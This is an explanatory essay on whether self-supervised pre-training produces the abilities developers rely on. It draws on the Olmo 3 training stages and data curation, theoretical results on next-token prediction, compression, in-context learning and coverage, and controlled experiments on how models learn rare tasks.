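# Does self-supervised pre-training produce the abilities that developers rely on?

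## What pre-training is and how far it is unguided

A foundation model is a large neural network trained on broad data so that it can be adapted to many tasks. Chat assistants and coding tools run on such models. Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict parts of its own data. For a language model, this means predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. At this stage, nobody shows the model what counts as a good translation or a sound proof. Downstream developers, who build products and services on models usually trained by another organisation, still rely on them to translate and reason. Some of these abilities may come from pre-training and some from the shorter, more deliberate training that follows, and it is often hard to tell which.

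*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021), a survey by more than a hundred researchers at Stanford University, coined the term "foundation model". The researchers wanted a name for something unfinished that serves as a common base for others to build on, and they organised their account around emergence and homogenisation.

Bommasani and colleagues used "emergence" to mean that training induces a system's behaviour implicitly, whereas programmers constructed the behaviour of older software. Later writers often use the word more narrowly, for abilities that appear suddenly as models grow. Their main example was GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which had 175 billion weights (the adjustable numbers inside a network), compared with 1.5 billion in its predecessor, GPT-2. GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a description or a few examples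 in the prompt, with no change to its weights. According to the report, nobody had trained for this ability, called in-context learning, or expected it. "Homogenisation" meant that methods, and then the models themselves, were converging. By 2021 almost every leading language system was an adaptation of one of a few models, so an improvement or defect in one of those models would reach every product built on it. The combination worried Bommasani and colleagues because the field was deploying these models widely while their characteristics were "in general poorly understood". Nobody could properly explain how the models worked, predict their failures or list their abilities.

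### How next-token prediction works

A program called a tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, each a word or a piece of one, from a fixed vocabulary. The model reads the tokens up to some point and computes a score for every entry in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities: it raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results sum to one. Then comes the comparison with the text. Yuan, Shao and Li (2025), in *Information Capacity*, give the standard account, in which training maximises the probability of the token that actually came next, or, what is the same thing, minimises its negative logarithm. Averaged over *n* tokens, this is the cross-entropy loss, also called log-perplexity:

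loss = −(1/*n*) Σ ln *p*(token *i* | all earlier tokens)

Suppose a model is trained on the sentence "The capital of France is Paris", and after the first five words it gives "Paris" a probability of 0.25. The loss on that token is −ln 0.25, or 1.39 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If further training raises the probability to 0.5, the loss falls to 0.69. The loss would be zero if the model were certain of the right token, and 6.91 if it gave that token a probability of 0.001. Every doubling of the probability reduces the loss by the same 0.69 nats, so going from 0.001 to 0.002 reduces it as much as going from 0.25 to 0.5.

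Yuan and colleagues point out that using logarithms to base 2 only rescales the loss. The two values above become 2 bits and 1 bit, and the total is then close to the length to which a compression program could shrink the text using the model's probabilities. Raising *e* to the power of the average loss gives the perplexity, which is the number of equally likely tokens the model is in effect choosing among. A loss of 1.39, for example, gives a perplexity of 4. Some developers also treat perplexity as a forecast of ability.

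Backpropagation computes how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, and an optimiser then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. At the output, the slope of the loss with respect to a token's score is the token's probability, minus one if it is the true token. If the true token is "Paris" and the model gives it a probability of 0.25, the update pushes its score up with strength 0.75 and pushes the other tokens' scores down with a combined strength of 0.75, with the likeliest pushed down hardest. If "Paris" is already at 0.99, the scores barely change. This arithmetic is the same whether the passage is a recipe, a forum quarrel or a proof.

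Other models predict other parts of their data. BERT, a 2018 Google model, learned by filling in hidden words from the context on both sides, as in "I like ___ sprouts". An image model can treat pixels as tokens and predict them in order. SimCLR, also for images, makes two altered copies of a photograph and trains the network to produce similar representations for them and different ones for other photographs. All of these methods are "self-supervised", meaning that the training targets come from the data and no person labels anything.

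### The stages of training, and what a developer receives

Olmo 3, a family of language models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, has one of the fullest public records of any recent model. The team built it in two sizes, with 7 and 32 billion weights, and released the data, the code and the checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, *Olmo 3*, 2025).

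The base model comes out of three successive stages, all of which use next-token prediction. After pre-training on the broad corpus comes mid-training, which keeps the objective and changes the data to a smaller, selected set rich in mathematics, code and instructions. A further stage lengthens the text the model can take in at once, from 8,192 tokens to 65,536. The team tested the model after each of them:

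| Stage | Tokens (7B / 32B) | Mathematics score (7B / 32B) | Code score (7B / 32B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 5.93 trillion / 5.5 trillion | 23.5 / 48.4 | 19.8 / 29.8 |
| Mid-training | 100 billion / 100 billion in each of two runs, then merged | 59.8 / 69.7 | 31.9 / 39.7 |
| Long-context extension | 50 billion / 100 billion | 54.4 / 61.4 | 30.6 / 39.7 |

Post-training then turns the base model into something people can use. For the 32-billion-parameter model that reasons at length before it answers, post-training began with supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. The model went through about 2.25 million prompts with worked answers twice. Preference training came next, using pairs of answers in which one was better than the other. The last step was reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training makes those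 with higher rewards more likely. The reward often comes from a program that checks the result. The base stages took about 47 of the 56 days, and base-model development used more than 90 per cent of the computing.

A developer can download Olmo 3 as a base model, a reasoning model, a quicker chat model, or any checkpoint in between. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a newer open model, trained on AMD's chips, that also has released weights from every major stage. Most developers have less to work with. Qwen 3 32B, which Ettinger and colleagues use as a comparison, has no released base version, and makers of closed models typically sell access only to the post-trained system. Developers using these models therefore observe only the combined result of all the training stages.

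### What "unguided" leaves out

Pre-training is unguided only in the sense that nobody labels the data, which is what people usually mean by the term. The developer chooses and filters the data, and may add text that resembles the tasks the model will later perform, such as questions with answers, instructions with responses, and step-by-step reasoning.

Ettinger and colleagues heavily selected the web data used to pre-train Olmo 3. They started with 252.6 billion web documents. Filters for spam, adult content, repetition, length and language (only English stayed) reduced these to 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. The team then sorted the remaining documents into 24 topics and, within each topic, into 20 grades of quality. A small classifier assigned the grades, and its training examples of good text came largely from collections of instructions and chatbot conversations.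 Web pages that resembled an assistant's output were therefore more likely to be included in the corpus, and to be included several times. The final mixture drew on 3.15 billion distinct web documents, about one in eighty of those in the original crawl.

The team used test scores to set the proportions of the training data. It trained many models of 30 million weights each on different mixtures and measured how well each one predicted the correct answers to a set of benchmark questions. It then fitted a statistical model to the results and searched for the mixture with the best predicted average. For web text, the search raised the shares of science, mathematics and software far above their natural levels. In trials with models of a billion weights, the new mixture improved the average score but slightly worsened results on 13 of 54 tasks. When the team aimed the same search at mathematics,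 coding or question answering, it produced mixtures that favoured the chosen skill. A corpus built this way is still unlabelled, but its developers have chosen which abilities it should favour.

The Olmo team deliberately kept task data out of the first stage, although forums and exercise pages on the open web supply some anyway. There was too little task data to matter among trillions of tokens, and its large effect on test scores would have spoiled comparisons between other sources. The team added it in mid-training. The entries in the published recipe sum to 6.1 per cent of mid-training tokens for instruction data, 8.3 per cent for written-out reasoning, 13.9 per cent for synthetic questions and answers, and about 29 per cent for synthetic mathematics and Python code. Ordinary web pages, papers and repository code make up a little over two-fifths. One of the instruction sets, Flan, consists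 of older labelled benchmarks rewritten as text through templates, so the model also learns to predict human labels as tokens.

Mid-training accounts for less than 2 per cent of the tokens, yet the smaller model's mathematics score more than doubled over it. However, mid-training changes many things at once, and some of the added problems imitate the training set of a benchmark that counts towards the score. To isolate the effect of the instructions and reasoning traces, Ettinger and colleagues ran an intermediate version of the mid-training mixture with and without them, holding the total number of tokens fixed. With them, the base model scored higher on every group of tests, including mathematics (48.7 against 43.1), and its average was 50.7 against 48.8. The team had not yet removed benchmark questions from the data, so part of the gain may be leakage. Still, the base model plainly learned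 something from material meant for an assistant.

The model can pick up formatting habits just as fast. In a short trial, the team left in the special markers that separate turns of a conversation, which had not appeared in pre-training. The model began to print these markers in its answers, so the grading program could no longer parse them, and the score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 49 per cent to zero. The released mixture uses plain line breaks instead.

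Other developers draw the line between the stages elsewhere. In *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), pre-training consists of 10 trillion general tokens, another trillion from the same corpus after much stricter filtering, and 0.9 trillion that lengthen the context and add reasoning and agent data. The developers refer to the final pre-trained model only after all of this. *EngGPT2* (2026) lists only three datasets for its mid-training stage, all of them reasoning or post-training collections. The largest, at 46 per cent, is the set that the Olmo team built for supervised fine-tuning, which is part of post-training.

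Base models trained without deliberately added instructions are therefore fairly rare among current releases. The evidence for this is a series of examples, because a proper count would need information that most developers withhold. Bommasani and colleagues complained in 2021 that training data were being chosen on "unspecified or unclear principles". *What Carries Forward?* (2026) checked the documentation of 41 model releases. All of them described the stages of training and 37 gave the amount of data, but only three met the criterion for reporting which domains the data came from, and none met the criterion for reporting overlap between training data and tests. None of the 27 releases that provided weights but no reproducible recipe documented its domains adequately.

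This affects how to interpret any experiment that starts from "a base model". If the model follows instructions, works through a problem step by step or flatters the user, the habit may come from raw web text or from a few billion tokens of assistant-like material that developers added near the end of training. Researchers can check this in the open releases by testing the checkpoint from before mid-training, but for most other models only the developer can do so.

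### Dividing the question

The question of whether self-supervised pre-training produces the abilities that developers rely on is too coarse to settle as it stands. The larger Olmo 3 base model scored 43.8 per cent on MATH, a collection of competition problems. The reasoning version, after the longest run of reinforcement learning, scored 96.2 per cent when allowed tens of thousands of tokens of working. Because the testing conditions differ, the gap does not measure what post-training taught, and even a fair comparison would not settle where the skill came from.

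To show that pre-training produces a given ability, researchers have to find it in a model before later training, and ideally show that it depends on particular data. A correct answer from the finished product doesn't establish either.

Later training can create an ability or elicit one, which means making reliable or visible something the model can already do. Suppose a base model solves a certain problem in 2 per cent of its attempts. A user who asks once will probably conclude that the model cannot solve it. But the chance that at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds, called pass@*k*, is 1 − (1 − 0.02)^*k*, which reaches 87 per cent at a hundred attempts. The probability that the base model gives to good answers is called its coverage. Reinforcement learning that raises the single-attempt rate from 2 to 80 per cent may only have concentrated the model on answers it already produced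 occasionally. If the coverage was practically zero, the training had to add something for the ability to appear. Even where pre-training did supply a skill, a modest amount of fine-tuning might have taught the same skill to a model that lacked it.

Another question is whether anyone could have predicted what the model would learn. GPT-3's in-context learning is the usual example of an ability that pre-training produced and that, according to the Stanford account, nobody expected. The maker asks this question before an expensive training run, using small trial models and a falling loss curve as evidence. A developer asks it later, about a particular model and use, and usually has only the published scores and whatever the maker has chosen to document.

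## Theory: why learning to predict text can teach other skills

Pre-training lowers a model's average loss on the next token, but developers want a program that can do a task such as sorting reviews or answering questions. Several theorists have tried to prove that a lower loss must help with such tasks. Their proofs hold under certain conditions, so how much they explain depends on how often real tasks meet those conditions.

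### Sorting film reviews by completing a sentence

*A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (Saunshi, Malladi and Arora, 2020) begins with text classification, such as deciding whether a film review is favourable. One can add the words "This movie is" to the end of the review and look at a language model's probabilities for the next word. "Good" should be more likely after a favourable review than after a hostile one. Without the added words, most of the probability would go to words that start a new sentence, such as "The", which reveal little about the reviewer's opinion.

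This example of the method uses invented numbers. After a favourable review, the next word is "good" with probability 0.12, "great" with 0.08, "bad" with 0.03 and "boring" with 0.02. Other words share the remaining 0.75. The two words of praise have a weight of +1, the two words of blame −1 and every other word 0. The weighted sum is 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15, which is positive, so the method classes the review as favourable. For a hostile review with the praise and blame probabilities swapped, the sum is −0.15.

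This score is a linear function of the next-word probabilities. Saunshi and colleagues call a classification task (τ, *B*)-natural if some set of weights, none larger than *B* in absolute value, achieves an average loss of at most τ on the true next-word probabilities. One loss they allow is the hinge loss, which is zero when the score has the right sign and a size of at least 1, and rises steadily as the score falls short of that. The score for the favourable review above has the right sign, but its hinge loss is 0.85. Multiplying all the weights by 6.7 brings the score to 1 and the loss to zero, so this task needs a *B* of about 6.7. Without "This movie is", the four adjectives might have a tenth of the probability, and *B* would have to be 67.

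Now take a real model, whose cross-entropy loss is at most ε above the lowest achievable. The theorem states that, on a (τ, *B*)-natural task, the best linear classifier on the model's own probabilities satisfies

classification loss ≤ τ + √(2*B*²ε/γ)

The last symbol, γ, accounts for the difference between the task's texts and the whole corpus. If film reviews make up a thousandth of the corpus, γ is 0.001, because in the worst case all of the model's errors fall on reviews. The square root comes from Pinsker's inequality, a standard result that limits how far two probability distributions can differ when the excess loss is small.

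Cutting ε from 0.04 to 0.01 halves √ε, and therefore the second term. Halving the term again requires an ε of 0.0025. The bound is loose. With *B* at 6.7 and γ at 1, the second term falls from 1.9 to 0.95, but even a classifier that gives every review a score of zero has a hinge loss of only 1. With γ at 0.001, ε would have to be about a ten-millionth of a nat for the term to fall to 0.1. We also can't calculate ε for an actual model, because nobody knows the lowest achievable loss on real text. The theorem helps explain whether increasing each quantity raises or lowers the bound, but it is of little use for predicting how accurate a given classifier will be.

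The experiments are more encouraging than the bound. Saunshi and colleagues tested a small GPT-2 model on a standard collection of film-review sentences, adding a prompt to each. A linear classifier that used the model's probabilities for about 30 chosen words was right 85.4 per cent of the time. One that used all 768 of the model's internal features reached 89.4 per cent, and fine-tuning the whole model reached 92.3 per cent. Most of what the task needed was therefore already in the next-word probabilities, and the labelled examples mainly set the classifier's weights. But the internal features did better than the theory can explain, as the researchers acknowledge.

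### From one word to a long passage

A single word can indicate sentiment, but a translation or a computer program can run to hundreds of tokens. A model with exactly the right next-token probabilities also has the right distribution over documents, however long, because the probability of a document is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Real models are slightly wrong at every token, though, and the errors could accumulate.

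In *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, Cao and Vempala (2025) prove that minimising next-token loss produces a network whose output is hard to distinguish from real text by tests of limited size and running time. Each test reads a text up to some point, together with the next *k* tokens, and returns 0 or 1. For example, it might return 1 if a bracket fails to close or a sum is wrong. Its advantage is the difference between how often it returns 1 on the model's continuations and on real ones, averaged over positions in the text. No such test has an advantage above a chosen level δ. The size of the network grows in proportion to *k*²(ℓ + *k*)/δ⁴, where ℓ is the size of the largest test, so halving δ multiplies the size by sixteen. The formula does not include document length, so the guarantee for each window of *k* tokens is as good late in a book as on its first page.

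The proof uses any successful test to improve the model, and nobody has to design the tests or know what they are. If a test has an advantage of δ, a somewhat larger network can contain the test and lower the probability of the continuations it flags. This reduces the loss by at least δ²/(4*k*) per token, which is 0.00025 nats for a window of 10 tokens and an advantage of 0.1. So if training a somewhat larger network to its minimum reduces the loss by less than that, no such test existed. The loss cannot fall for ever, and Cao and Vempala show that, with probability at least 0.9, trying two network sizes is enough.

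This is a stronger reason to expect coherent text than the classification theorem gives, but Cao and Vempala prove the result only for recurrent networks, which process text one token at a time and carry a memory forward. Most current language models are transformers, which access earlier tokens directly. The proof also assumes that training finds the lowest loss possible for a network of a given size, which ordinary gradient descent is not guaranteed to do.

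The running time is also a problem, because its bound grows exponentially with *k*. An example from the same paper suggests why a much better bound is unlikely. To complete "The prime factors of 49990139543 are ...", a model has to factor the number, and most computer scientists believe that this takes impractically long for large enough numbers. Checking an answer takes only a multiplication, so a small, fast network that passed every easy test would be able to factor large numbers.

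A model that matches its training text also reproduces the mistakes in that text. If a tenth of the sums in a corpus are wrong, a model whose output is indistinguishable from the corpus will get about a tenth of its sums wrong.

### Prediction as compression

Neither theorem explains what a network has to learn to lower its loss, but the link between loss and compressed length offers an intuitive answer. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) traces the idea back to Claude Shannon's 1948 work.

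Arithmetic coding links prediction to compression. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with the string "AIXI". The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first letters in proportion to the model's probabilities. "A" has probability 0.45, so the coder keeps the part from 0 to 0.45 and divides it in the same way for the second letter. "I" has probability 0.6 after "A", so the coder keeps the part from 0.09 to 0.36, which has a width of 0.27. Each further letter narrows the interval. A decoder with the same model can recover the string from any number inside the final interval, and a narrower interval takes more binary digits to specify. The final width is the product of all the letters' probabilities, and the number of bits needed is close to −log₂ of that width, which is the cross-entropy loss in base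 2, summed over the text.

In a line such as "17 × 24 = 408", the answer takes 9.8 bits to store if a model predicts only that a three-digit number comes next and treats all 900 as equally likely. It takes almost none if the model can multiply. Learning to multiply therefore lowers the loss, as does learning a grammatical rule or the capital of France. How much it lowers the loss depends on the corpus. If such a calculation appears once in a million tokens, learning to multiply saves about 0.00001 bits per token, and the network may reduce its loss more by using the same weights for something else. Compression thus explains why training might produce a skill, but does not establish whether it will.

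Delétang and colleagues tested how well language models compress data other than text. Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion weights trained mainly on text, compressed small patches of photographs to 43.4 per cent of their size and recorded speech to 16.4 per cent. PNG, an image format, compressed the patches to 58.5 per cent, and FLAC, an audio format, compressed the speech to 30.3 per cent. Chinchilla's weights stayed fixed, so it could adapt to each image or recording only by using the part it had already processed. Much smaller transformers trained only on Wikipedia did badly on both images and speech, and made the image data about twice as large. They differed from Chinchilla in size and training data, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two.

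The favourable figures also leave out the size of the compressor. Llama 2, a model with 7 billion weights, reduced a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9 per cent of its original size. But storing the model takes about 14 gigabytes, and with that included, the compressed version is about fourteen times as large as the original. These ratios alone are therefore weaker evidence of general understanding, since a large enough model can store a great deal of information in its weights.

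### In-context learning as working out what kind of document this is

Chinchilla's adaptation to images is a form of in-context learning. Xie, Liang and colleagues argue in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) that next-token prediction indirectly trains models to learn in context. A document usually keeps to one kind of content. A short biography, for instance, tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict later sentences well, a model has to use the earlier ones to work out the kind of document, which Xie and colleagues call a latent concept.

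Their example is a prompt with "Albert Einstein was German" on one line, "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" on the next, and then "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish". In the theory, the model averages its predictions over all the concepts it has learned, weighting each by how well it fits the prompt:

*p*(output | prompt) = Σ *p*(output | concept, prompt) × *p*(concept | prompt)

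The sum runs over concepts and becomes an integral when they vary continuously. The model learned these concepts in pre-training, and the prompt only selects among them. Suppose, for simplicity, that there are only two concepts, lists of nationalities with a starting probability of 0.1 and lists of occupations with 0.9, and that each example in the prompt is five times as likely under nationalities. One example raises the probability of nationalities to 36 per cent, two raise it to 74 and three to 93.

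Prompts, however, can combine text in ways that ordinary documents rarely do, such as jumping from "German" straight to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues prove that the method still reaches the best possible predictions as examples accumulate, provided that each example adds more information about the concept than the unusual format takes away. The proof assumes that the prompt's concept is among those in the pre-training data and that documents come from a mixture of hidden Markov models, which are simple generators that move between unseen states and emit a token from each.

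To test the theory, they built a small synthetic corpus of this kind. Both transformers and an older type of recurrent network learned to use examples in the prompt, and accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. When they removed the concept structure from the data, in-context learning became much worse. This is good evidence that training on coherent documents can produce the ability, though the corpus was far simpler than the web.

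Later theorists have relaxed some of these assumptions. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) describes an analysis in which the error is at most log(*N*)/*t*, where *N* is the number of components in the mixture that generates the data and *t* is the context length.

It is less clear whether large language models perform this inference. If someone puts the chance of heads at 60 per cent, the next toss may change their forecast, but the average of the two possible new forecasts, weighted by the current chance of each outcome, should still be 60 per cent. Statisticians call this the martingale property, and a Bayesian reasoner's forecasts have it whenever the order of the data carries no information. *AutoElicit* (2024) reports evidence from other researchers that language models violate the property, which suggests that their in-context learning is not strictly Bayesian.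 The models may still approximate Bayesian inference well enough for the account to be useful.

### Coverage: whether a good answer will turn up

A developer can often generate several answers with a model and use a test suite or some other check to pick the best. If the model gives a correct answer with probability *p*, it takes about 1/*p* attempts on average to find one, which is 100 attempts when *p* is 0.01 and a million when *p* is 0.000001. Reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers has much the same difficulty, because the model has to produce a correct answer before training can make that answer more likely.

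Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, argue that pre-training helps later training mainly by giving good answers enough probability. Their coverage profile measures how often it fails to do so:

Cov*ₙ* = the share of responses, drawn from the data, for which *p*(data)/*p*(model) ≥ *N*

*N* is the number of attempts, and a lower Cov*ₙ* is better. If Cov*ₙ* is 0.1 for *N* = 100, a tenth of the data's responses are at least a hundred times rarer in the model's output than in the data.

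A model with a lower loss can solve fewer problems when it is allowed many attempts. Suppose there are ten problems, and for each one the data always contain the same correct answer. Model A gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 on nine problems and one in a billion on the tenth. Model B gives it 0.1 on all ten. The average loss over whole answers is 2.17 nats for A and 2.30 for B. With one attempt per problem, A solves about eight on average and B solves one. With a hundred attempts per problem, B will almost certainly solve all ten and A only nine. Cov*ₙ for *N* = 100 is 0.1 for A and zero for B.

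The loss is even less informative for long answers. An excess of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over 1,000 tokens. Under one simple bound in the paper, the number of attempts needed is roughly *e* raised to the excess loss divided by the tolerated error. For 10 nats and an error of 0.1, this is more than 10⁴³ attempts. In practice, models often find correct answers of that length in far fewer attempts.

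Chen and colleagues explain this with their main theorem, which shows that next-token training improves coverage faster than it improves the loss over whole sequences, and that the bound on coverage has no explicit dependence on length. This happens because each training example to which the model gives a probability *N* times too low reduces its log-likelihood by about log *N*. A model with many such examples would fit the training set worse than the true distribution does, so it could not be the best-fitting model. But a few rare cases can make the loss enormous. If an event has a probability of 0.001 and does not occur in 100 observations, the best-fitting model gives it zero probability. The expected loss is then infinite, even though the model covers all but one case in a thousand.

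In a small experiment on a graph-reasoning task, the gap between the model's distribution and the true one kept shrinking during training, while coverage sometimes got worse. When the model had many attempts, coverage predicted success better than the gap did. Developers cannot measure coverage directly, because they do not know the true distribution of text. Chen and colleagues propose comparing checkpoints in pairs and counting how often one gives a real example at least *N* times the probability that the other does. In the experiment, the checkpoint chosen this way was better than the one with the smallest gap.

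The theory fits sample-and-select methods better than it fits reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for picking the best of *N* answers, but they leave open the minimal conditions for reinforcement learning. Pass@*k* experiments on trained models give more direct evidence on that question.

### Which tasks do the theorems apply to?

All these arguments assume that the training text already contains the task in some form. For classification, words that indicate the label have to follow the text often enough. For in-context learning, the prompt has to match a kind of document in the corpus. Chen and colleagues assume that a response drawn from the data has at least some minimum probability of being good. If that probability is one in ten, their guarantee for the task is ten times weaker than their guarantee for imitating the data.

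These assumptions are reasonable for sentiment or nationality, but whether they hold for designing an experiment or finding an unfamiliar bug is much harder to judge. A linear classifier can test whether a sorting task is natural, but open-ended work has no comparable check. People find out by training a model and testing it, then use the theory to explain successes after the fact.

*On the Power of Foundation Models* (Yuan, 2022) uses category theory, the branch of mathematics that describes objects by their relations to one another, to study what a model could do with unlimited data, unlimited computing power and perfect training. The paper proves that prompting alone can solve a task if and only if the task is "representable" in the structure that the pre-training task defines. Roughly, there must be a single object, usable as the prompt, whose relations to all the inputs supply the answers.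 For instance, a model that has learned only to recognise how far an image has been rotated may be unable to identify what the image shows when prompted. Fine-tuning can overcome this limit in principle, given enough labelled data and a pre-training task that extracts enough information. The limit on prompting holds at any scale, but the proof gives no practical way to decide whether a particular language task is representable.

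Wang (2026), in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction*, writes that why token prediction produces broadly useful representations remains "incompletely understood". His theorems concern embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a network represents tokens. Under some regularity conditions, accurate prediction places tokens close together if they occur in similar contexts. The error in this result is of order √(*e*/*q*), where *e* is the prediction error and *q* is the frequency of the rarer token. With a prediction error of 0.0001, this term is 0.1 for a token that makes up a hundredth of the text. It rises to 1 for a token that makes up a ten-thousandth, which is as large as the distance it is meant to bound, so the theorem guarantees nothing there. The theory is therefore weakest for rare words, which include much of the specialist language that some products need.

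Two models can also predict equally well and still differ in usefulness. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) trained models to fill in masked words in artificial languages, for which they could calculate the lowest possible loss. They then trained linear classifiers to recover hidden grammatical categories from three sets of features. The first set came from inside a transformer with ordinary training. The second came from inside a transformer with the same architecture but an added objective designed to spoil its features without raising its loss. The third was the exact word probabilities.

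| Source of the features | Pre-training loss | Accuracy, task A | Accuracy, task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training designed to spoil transfer | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Exact word probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The account that Saunshi, Malladi and Arora gave does not easily explain the last row. Perfect probabilities were the worst features of the three, so something beyond its predictions made the ordinary transformer useful. This result does not contradict the theorem, which gives only an upper limit on the error, but the theorem leaves much of the success unexplained. Larger models also transferred better than smaller ones with the same pre-training loss, as Xie and colleagues had already seen with in-context learning. Some models even kept improving on the later task after their pre-training loss had stopped falling.

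Liu and colleagues attribute the differences to the training algorithm. Many settings of the weights give the same loss, and the random noise in gradient descent tends to push the network towards flat regions, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. In a further comparison, the ordinary transformer scored 8.0 on their measure of sharpness and the spoiled one 19.3, and the ordinary, flatter model transferred better. They prove that training moves towards flat regions under idealised conditions, but they establish the link between flatness and usefulness only for a toy language of matching brackets. The experiments used simplified data and models very close to the lowest possible loss, which took too much computation to reach on real text.

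Later work has supported the general finding. Chen and colleagues cite it along with four studies from 2025 in which a better next-token predictor did not reliably do better after further training. Wang offers a partial explanation, which is that the architecture helps determine which representation a network learns when several predict equally well. In his analysis, a network that applies the same block of layers repeatedly tends to learn representations that it can rebuild reliably from their context.

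Coverage cannot fill this gap because it depends only on a model's output probabilities, which were nearly the same for the two transformers in the table. Such differences matter most to developers who fine-tune a model or train a classifier on its features, since they build on its internal representations as well as its predictions.

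## Experiments that control the training data

Theorems about pre-training have to assume that the corpus contains a task in some form, whereas an experimenter can control whether it does. The experimenter trains several models from random starting weights on data with known contents, keeps the architecture and the amount of text the same, and changes one property of the data, such as how often a certain kind of example appears. If one model acquires a skill and another does not, the change in the data caused the difference, unless it came from random variation between runs. No other evidence on pre-training shows cause so directly. On the open web, subjects that come up often also tend to have clearer explanations and more worked examples, so a correlation between a subject's frequency and a model's skill at it could have several causes.

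These experiments are expensive because every comparison needs at least two full training runs. Allen-Zhu (2025) estimates in *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2* that training one model with 8 billion weights on a trillion tokens costs roughly $100,000. Runs on small synthetic datasets cost a hundred to a thousand times less than runs on ordinary text at that scale. Most researchers therefore use small models and invented tasks, and we can only infer whether their results hold for the largest commercial models.

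### Inserting a rare task into ordinary text

Large models learn some tasks that small ones never seem to learn. To find out why, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (*Why Larger Models Learn More*, 2026) inserted two artificial tasks into Dolma, an open corpus of ordinary text. They then trained models with the OLMo architecture, an earlier relative of Olmo 3, in five sizes from 4 million to 4 billion weights, on up to 210 billion tokens.

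Both tasks use 100 tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary, each with a hidden value from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, two of these tokens are followed by a third that indicates whether the first value is smaller than the second, as in "address analyze pony", where "pony" stands for "true". In the other task, modular addition, the third token is the one whose value equals the sum of the first two values, minus 100 if the sum is 100 or more. Strings like these hardly ever occur in ordinary text, so the researchers knew how often they had appeared in a model's training data. The researchers used half of each task's 10,000 possible pairs for training and the other half for testing, so a model that had only memorised its training examples would do badly on the test.

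The frequency ranged from one example every ten batches to about 1,000 examples per batch, where a batch is the group of passages a model processes before each update. At the lowest frequency, a full run of about 50,000 batches includes about 5,000 examples among 210 billion tokens.

The larger models learned the tasks from much less frequent examples than the smaller ones did, and they could also answer pairs they had never seen. On modular addition, only larger models with frequent examples showed grokking, a sudden improvement on new cases well after a network has memorised its training examples. Within a run, models learned the more frequent tasks first. To check that their chosen frequencies were realistic, Huang and colleagues also tracked two tasks that occur naturally in the corpus. One was adding small numbers, and the other was continuing the phrase "it has increased from" one number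 "to" a larger one.

### How common tasks overwrite rare ones

To explain the result, Huang and colleagues analysed a much simpler network that learns 32 regression tasks at once. Each task depends on several features of the input, and all the tasks share one layer with room for *N* features. The researchers prove that the best such layer keeps the *N* features with the highest utility, where

utility of a feature = frequency of its task × how much of that task's error the feature removes

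Suppose a common task makes up 95 per cent of the data and a rare one 5 per cent. For each task, the first feature removes 1 unit of error, the second 1/4, the third 1/9 and the fourth 1/16. Multiplying these by each task's share of the data gives the common task's features utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.06, and the rare task's best feature 0.05. A network with room for four features will use all of them on the common task, however long it trains. With room for five, it will start to learn the rare task. But if the rare task's share rises to 12 per cent, its best feature will rank third, and a network with room for only three will learn it.

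In the simulations, only wide networks learned tasks that made up as little as 0.25 per cent of the data, and training for up to ten times longer did not improve the results. Every network could represent any one of the tasks, but the narrow ones failed to learn the rare tasks because they had to learn them alongside the common ones.

The theorem describes the best possible network, but real training proceeds batch by batch. When a rare example arrives, the update moves some weights towards the rare task. If common tasks need the same weights, the following batches move them back. In the simplest case that Huang and colleagues analyse, a single neuron serves two tasks, and the share of the rare-task learning that survives *G* common-task updates is roughly

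(1 − 2η)^*G*

where η is the learning rate, or the size of each step. With η at 0.01, about 82 per cent survives ten updates and 13 per cent survives a hundred. If rare examples are a hundred batches apart, the neuron starts almost from scratch each time.

A larger network has enough capacity to learn nearly all the useful features of the common tasks. Once it has learned them, little error remains on those tasks, so they produce only weak updates. The size of the common-task gradient is at most 2√(λδ), where λ is the largest utility among the common features and δ is the part of the common-task signal that the network has not yet captured. This limit halves when δ falls to a quarter of its value. The network then retains what it learned from one rare example until the next, so the learning accumulates.

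If this explanation is right, the spacing of rare examples should matter even when their number stays the same. The researchers tested this by giving some OLMo models one comparison example per batch, others ten examples every ten batches, and so on up to a hundred every hundred. Models with long gaps had a higher loss on the task, but short gaps made almost no difference.

The researchers also measured, for the neurons most involved in the comparison task, the cosine similarity between the update from ordinary text and the direction that would most improve the task. A value of zero means that ordinary text neither helps nor harms the task on those neurons. For the model with a billion weights, the similarity was almost exactly zero, with a spread of 0.02. For the model with 20 million weights, it averaged 0.10 with a spread of 0.09, so ordinary text kept moving the same weights by amounts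 that varied widely from batch to batch.

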